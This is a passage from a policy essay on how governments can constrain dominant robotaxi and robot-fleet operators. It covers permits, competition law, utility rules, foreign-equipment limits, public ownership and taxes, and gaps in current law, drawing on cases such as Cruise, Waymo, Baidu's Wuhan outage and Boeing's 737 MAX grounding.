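The authorities' reaction can also extend the effects of a stoppage to other operators. Apollo Go's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide kept running in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou after the Wuhan failure, according to Fakti.bg's *Около 200 автономни таксита блокираха внезапно в Китай*. But The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* says China stopped issuing new permits to the whole industry for several months. No company could add robotaxis to its fleet during that time,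 so Wuhan's passengers could not count on a rival expanding to fill the gap.

Even a small second operator helps protect against deliberate denial of service, because a threat to withdraw is weaker when customers have an alternative. But the two operators must not depend on a supplier that could stop both. Two bus companies that both drive Yutong buses could still lose them to a single decision by Yutong, and two delivery companies that rent the same robot model could lose both fleets when one licence lapses. A farmer with an old, unconnected tractor might be better protected than any of these companies, as long as the tractor can handle the harvest.

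## Can governments check the operators?

Few people can protect themselves from their supplier by keeping an old tractor. Most need a government that can make an operator change how its machines behave, whom they serve or who owns them. Each change involves a different layer of control over a working robot: the AI model, the dispatch system and ownership, respectively. Most legal tools reach only one or two of these layers.

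### Operating permits

Permits give officials the most control over the model, because officials can forbid machines to do something until the operator has fixed the problem. California used the most severe form of this power against Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

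The DMV's weak point was getting complete information from Cruise. The agency said Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging, and Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash.

Officials can also restrict a permit without withdrawing it. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from operating cars without a human driver on any California freeway. Three of its cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already made corrections for similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

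California's DMV has barred Waymo from freeways, but the company still serves the state on ordinary streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Its trips may become longer and more expensive, Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes. Officials can impose a penalty like this on a company that many people rely on because nobody loses the service altogether.

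California responded to the December 2025 blackout more slowly. In April 2026 the DMV adopted what a California State Assembly hearing paper calls the most significant update to its driverless car rules since 2018. Companies must now answer calls from police and fire crews within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Part of the package carries out a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, so the blackout can't explain all of the changes.

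Emergency officials can also send an electronic order to clear an area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says a company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes. A car blocked by traffic, or still waiting for an answer from remote staff, might be unable to leave.

State Senator Dave Cortese has proposed a bill to address the queue. It would limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. In March 2026 Waymo had about 43 cars for each remote operator. A hypothetical limit of 20 would have required 150 operators instead of 70.

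In August 2026, California's utilities regulator, which licenses passenger services separately from the DMV, let Waymo expand its robotaxi service across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In October, the state announced penalties for robotaxi companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

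Police can now act against single violations too. Officers in San Bruno once stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because there was no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice, which it must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* explains that if the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may limit where and how fast its cars drive, or revoke its permit. The threat of these restrictions matters more than the ticket. Vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman says in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company.

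After the Wuhan stoppage, China froze new permits, which held back even companies whose cars had worked normally. Chinese officials had earlier announced rules on software updates for autonomous vehicles, because an update can contain bugs or conceal a defect, as Perlo and colleagues note. Such rules apply directly to the model, but if officials have to approve each update, urgent repairs take longer.

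### Competition law

Merger control lets authorities keep a competitor independent by blocking its sale to another company, but it can't ensure that the competitor survives. In 2022 Amazon agreed to buy iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, for $1.7 billion. The European Commission feared that Amazon would make rival vacuum cleaners harder to find in its online shop, and Amazon dropped the deal in January 2024. iRobot then laid off almost a third of its staff, and in December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy and agreed to be taken over by Picea, its Chinese manufacturer.

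Merger control also does nothing about a company that grows by itself. Waymo bought cars, not rivals.

A government could instead make a company separate its dispatcher from its machines, so that other fleets could use the dispatcher on equal terms. In the best-known separation of this kind, the American government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the company gave up its local networks in 1984. These became seven regional companies, but four were back together under the AT&T name by the end of 2006. Ten years is a long time to wait for a remedy in robotics, because an operator may have replaced its whole system by then.

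Access to data affects the model layer, because a newcomer could train its model on data the leader has recorded. In September 2025, almost five years after the American government sued Google over its dominance in search, a judge ordered the company to share some search data with competitors but let it keep its Chrome browser. Since the same month, the European Union's Data Act has let people who own or rent a connected product send its data to another company, so a farmer could give a tractor's records to an independent repairer. The Act does much less to open up data from robotaxis, because a passenger neither owns nor rents the car. The company that receives the data also may not use it to develop a competing product.

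Interoperability would let customers of one dispatcher use another company's machines. The EU has similarly required WhatsApp to open its messaging service to other apps. But rivals also need a reason to connect. When Meta, WhatsApp's owner, launched the connection in Europe in November 2025, only two small apps took part.

### Utility rules

If no rival could realistically do the job, a government can regulate the operator the way it regulates a power grid. These rules mainly apply to the dispatch layer, since they determine whom the operator serves and at what price.

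Royal Mail, Britain's main postal company, has a legal duty to deliver letters to every address at one price. Its regulator, Ofcom, fined it £21 million in October 2025 for delivering only 77 percent of first-class letters on time, against a target of 93 percent. Three months earlier, Ofcom had relaxed the duty, letting the company deliver second-class letters every other weekday. A robot operator that found remote districts expensive to serve could likewise pay fines for a while and press for a looser rule.

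Price limits have a similar weakness. Ofcom caps the price of second-class stamps but not first-class ones. Between spring 2019 and spring 2025, the price of a second-class stamp rose 43 percent, from 61p to 87p, while the price of a first-class stamp rose 143 percent, from 70p to £1.70. Falling letter volumes explain part of both increases, but the gap suggests that if a city capped only ordinary delivery charges, priority charges might rise much faster.

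A third duty is to let rivals use an operator's facilities. In 1912 the US Supreme Court found that a group of railway companies controlled the terminals and river crossings at St Louis. It let the shared network survive on condition that any other railway could use it on fair terms. A court could require the same of a company that owned all of a city's charging stations or robot depots. Someone would then have to set a fair price while knowing less about the costs than the owner.

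### Limits on foreign machines

In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment in the United States, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones for national security reasons. Models it had already approved could stay on sale. A March 2026 Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer would place a similar limit on ground robots, forbidding federal agencies to buy or operate those from companies controlled by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

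These measures concern who makes the machine, which doesn't reliably show who controls it. Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *The Robot Is Not the Problem* objects that under the Senate bill, an American company could license a robot model from the Chinese maker Unitree, install it in an American-built robot and sell that robot to the government. Waymo already pairs American software with a Chinese-based vehicle, installing its own driving system in its newest cars, which are based on a vehicle from the carmaker Zeekr.

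Governments can instead regulate the software. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned Chinese and Russian driving and communications software from new passenger cars, beginning with the 2027 model year. The ban covers the AI models that drive the cars, but it excludes only certain foreign companies. It does not limit domestic operators, and it protects American robotaxi companies from competition with Baidu.

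### Public ownership and taxes

A government may be able to redistribute an operator's earnings even if it can't change what the operator does. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend gives Alaskans no say over the oil companies. It also isn't secure, because state politicians set the amount each year, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

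Korinek would give workers a small share of the extra output that AGI produces. In one of his scenarios, full automation arrives within 20 years and the economy then grows by 18 percent a year. After 14 years of growth at that rate, a twentieth of output would be worth half of what the whole economy produced at the start. This is a projection from a model, and Korinek acknowledges that agreeing on such a transfer could be politically difficult.

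A tax on the machines themselves would need a rule for what counts as a robot, including whether one dispatching system that replaces 50 clerks does. A tax on robot arms alone would encourage companies to automate in other ways. South Korea came close to a robot tax in 2017, when it reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation.

Ownership can also give governments control. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share", a single share that lets it veto certain decisions. That September, the government reportedly threatened a veto to keep US Steel from ending steel processing at an Illinois plant. A city could demand such a share before a robot operator became indispensable. How well the share works would depend on the officials who hold it, who might use it to protect jobs before an election or to punish a critic.

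### What existing laws leave out

In 2025, Perlo and colleagues reviewed the rules of the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. They sorted the risks of embodied AI into 12 kinds and graded how well existing policy for conventional robots, autonomous vehicles and software agents covered each one. Policy covered physical harm comparatively well. All three economic risks (job losses, inequality and the concentration of power) received the lowest grade for all three technologies.

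That grade is a little harsh for concentration of power, because Perlo and colleagues discuss employment law under this heading but not competition law, which can at least block a merger or punish a company for shutting out rivals. But no competition authority has a duty to ask how a city would manage if its largest robot operator stopped operating.

Rules on physical harm hold different parties responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes one company legally responsible for how a self-driving car behaves and provides for a licensed operator of cars that carry no driver. In Germany, the "keeper" of a highly automated car (roughly its owner) is strictly liable for injuries. Perlo and colleagues think the German rule doesn't account for the many companies that may have shaped the car's behaviour, including the one that last updated its software.

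The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers many kinds of robot, requires tests before sale and forbids a machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. That limit suits a welding arm much better than a humanoid sold to do almost any task. Perlo and colleagues also criticise the EU for inconsistent rules on safety records, since the regulation requires makers to keep them for a year and the AI Act for at least six months. A maker could satisfy both by keeping all records for a year. The regulation's requirement that people can correct a machine "at all times" is harder to interpret, because it could refer to an emergency stop, an instruction from remote staff or a software update.

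Most of the EU rules have yet to take effect. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). A law passed in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. Even then, the AI Act will largely not apply to robotaxis, because it leaves cars mostly to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

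American states have passed two kinds of law that might seem to fill the gap. The first kind covers developers of the most powerful general AI models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. California's covers developers that train a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents.

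Hardly any company meets this definition by running a fleet. π0, the open robot model, has only about three billion parameters, and its training almost certainly used thousands of times less computing than the threshold. The law covers Google because it trains Gemini, but it doesn't cover Google's sister company Waymo merely for running taxis. A delivery company that licensed a general model from a covered developer wouldn't normally be covered either. If AGI ran the robots, the law would apply to its developer, but the duties would concern disasters such as mass deaths or a model that escapes human control, and the operator could still decide which districts get food first.

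The second kind of law does apply to fleet operators. California's rules are one example, and Texas began requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles in May 2026, under a law passed a year earlier. These laws concern road safety, and neither limits how much of a city may depend on a single operator.

### Is slow observation the main risk?

Liu argues that such gaps are more dangerous than any single harm from robots. He calls the problem governance lag, meaning that companies deploy embodied AI faster than public institutions can see, understand and respond to its effects. He says the lag doesn't necessarily cause more harm than job losses, but it comes earlier in the causal chain, because a government can't soften a change it hasn't noticed.

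He divides the delay into three parts and suggests timing each one:

- The observational lag runs until reliable data show where robots work and which tasks they have taken over.
- The institutional lag runs from a confirmed signal to a real response, such as a new enforceable duty or a formal review. A press statement doesn't count.
- The distributive lag runs from a measurable loss of wages or hours to the arrival of help for the people affected.

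Ordinary statistics don't capture the first stage of automation. In a warehouse, for example, mobile robots take over moving goods while people continue to pick and pack them. Nobody loses a job at first, so employment figures don't change, although workers may already have fewer hours or less control over their pace. It is also easy to overlook how much power the company that supplies the AI model or platform may have over dozens of warehouses, because each one looks independent in the records.

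Liu's remedy has four parts. Large operators would regularly report which system and model version they use, where and for how many hours it runs, and how workers' hours change. Each company from model supplier to final user would have duties in proportion to what it controls, and records would connect each model version to its results. Crossing certain thresholds would automatically trigger a government response. Finally, employers would start paying into funds for retraining and wage support before many people had lost their jobs.

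For a pilot in warehouses, he suggests a review if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 percent within a year while people's hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10 percent. A review would also begin if one platform controlled more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market. He says the numbers are illustrative and untested.

If a regulator applied the second threshold to taxis, the result would depend heavily on how it defined the market. Waymo receives 15 percent of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco, which is far below one half. But it probably provided nearly all of the city's rides without a human driver, so a regulator who counted only automated capacity would have started a review years ago. That might be too early for a company with strong human competition, but it would give officials time to prepare while they still had alternatives.

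*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related case for acting early. It argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions continued at their usual pace. For decision-makers, this would be like living through an ordinary century while awake for only 100 minutes a day. Agreements to share power might also be feasible only beforehand, because nobody would yet know who would win.

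The record of robotaxis partly supports Liu, since Baidu left the Wuhan stoppage unexplained for months and Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleets. But people in San Francisco could see the stalled cars on the night of the blackout. The city lacked a telephone line that somebody answered and the authority to move the cars, and better statistics would not have supplied either. Liu's historical examples, late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, are also weak evidence, as he accepts, because both countries had many other troubles.

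The opposing view is that early rules protect companies that are already large. Many compliance costs are the same for every company. For example, an operator needs about five people to staff one emergency telephone around the clock. If those five people cost $500,000 a year, a newcomer with 50 cars spends $10,000 a car, while Waymo spends about $110. A rule meant to restrain the leader could therefore leave it with fewer rivals.

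Not every requirement has this effect. The California DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a company may offer driverless rides in ordinary cars. Waymo's cars cover that distance in California in just over three hours. Ten test cars each driving 100 miles a day would take 50 days, a modest delay for a company that has spent years on its software. China's freeze on new permits was a much greater obstacle, because no amount of work could overcome it.

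Evidence from another industry suggests that the danger is real. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites when the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers. They had mostly dropped smaller suppliers, and the market among suppliers had become 17 percent more concentrated. By the end of the year the sites used as many suppliers as before, so part of the effect was temporary.

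Liu would reduce the burden of reporting by setting duties according to a company's size and the risk of its work, so a small trial would face less reporting than a national fleet. This answers much of the objection to reporting, but not the objection that officials may choose the wrong rule while a technology is young. Liu himself cites the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and hardest to change once everyone depends on it. Reporting duties are a fairly safe early step because officials can easily repeal them, unlike a 20-year exclusive licence.

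### An operator with 70 percent of the trips

In a hypothetical city, one company's robotaxis carry 70 percent of all trips. The government introduces a rule requiring cars to pull over by themselves when they lose their connection. The company refuses because the change would take its engineers a year.

Suspending the company's permit would be legal and quick, but the city couldn't manage without its service for long. If the other carriers could each stretch their capacity by a quarter, they would take on another 7.5 of every 100 trips, leaving 62.5 unserved. A smaller penalty is far more credible. Cutting the company's permitted fleet by a tenth would remove about seven trips in 100, which the other carriers could only just absorb. The regulator could repeat the cut every few months as those carriers bought more cars.

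| Tool | Within a week | Within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating permit | Ban the cars from some roads, or cut the fleet by a tenth | Make further cuts as rivals grow | Cap the share of trips under any one permit |
| Competition law | Very little | Block purchases of rivals and open an investigation | Separate the dispatcher from the cars |
| Utility rules | Enforce duties already in the licence | Set fares and open depots to rivals | Replace the operator when its licence ends |
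| Limits on foreign machines | Nothing, if the company is domestic | Bar new foreign models | Replace foreign software and parts |
| Ownership and tax | Use a golden share, if there is one | Tax the company's trips | Pay for a public reserve fleet |

Only powers the government already holds are of much use in the first week of a dispute. By then it is too late to negotiate for a golden share or a right to take over the depots. The slower tools could change the market before the next dispute, but by themselves they wouldn't make the cars pull over this year.

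A city may have no power to grant or revoke an operator's permit. In August 2023 California's utilities regulator let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over city officials' objections. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles since 2017. A mayor in either state who wanted to restrict these services would first have to persuade the state government.

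The company can also threaten to leave. In May 2016 voters in Austin upheld a rule that required fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers, and Uber and Lyft stopped serving the city two days later. Several smaller services took their place within weeks. A year later Texas overrode the rule, and both companies came back. Austin could manage without them largely because the drivers owned their cars and could switch to another app. A robotaxi company would take its cars with it or leave them locked in their depots, so a replacement service couldn't use them.

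### When the operator is global

A permit covers only the territory of the government that issued it. California's freeway ban applied only in California, but Waymo withdrew from freeways in all its markets, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Cruise had likewise withdrawn its whole service in all its markets in 2023. Cars in Phoenix run much the same software as cars in San Francisco, and a company that kept using it elsewhere after one regulator found a problem with it would have a poor defence if somebody died.

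Both withdrawals were voluntary, however, and California is a market that few companies can risk losing. A small country has less influence. If complying with its safety rule cost a global operator $100 million and the country brought the operator $20 million a year in profit, the operator might well leave. If ten such countries adopted the rule together, the operator would lose $200 million a year in profit by leaving them all.

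Governments have acted together in this way against an unsafe machine. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Each could only close its own airspace or ground its own airlines' aircraft, but within days almost none of the roughly 390 in service worldwide were carrying passengers. The episode also exposed a weakness in oversight, because most countries had relied on the American regulator's approval of the aircraft and so repeated its mistake.

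Airlines had other aircraft, which made the decision easier. If a global system ran most of the trucks and warehouses in 50 countries, each government would have to weigh a possible fault against shortages that were certain to follow within days. Governments that had kept a second operator could stop the machines first, and the others might have to wait for those governments to find out what was wrong.

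A global operator's home government would have more power than other governments. It could order the company's engineers to change the software everywhere, or to cut off another country, and a foreign regulator might not learn of the order until the machines stopped. Liu proposes tying reporting duties to the place where the machines work, wherever their supplier is based. A government would then know which model its trucks ran on and who could update it. But it could keep the trucks running against the supplier's wishes only if it had its own copy of the model and staff who understood it.
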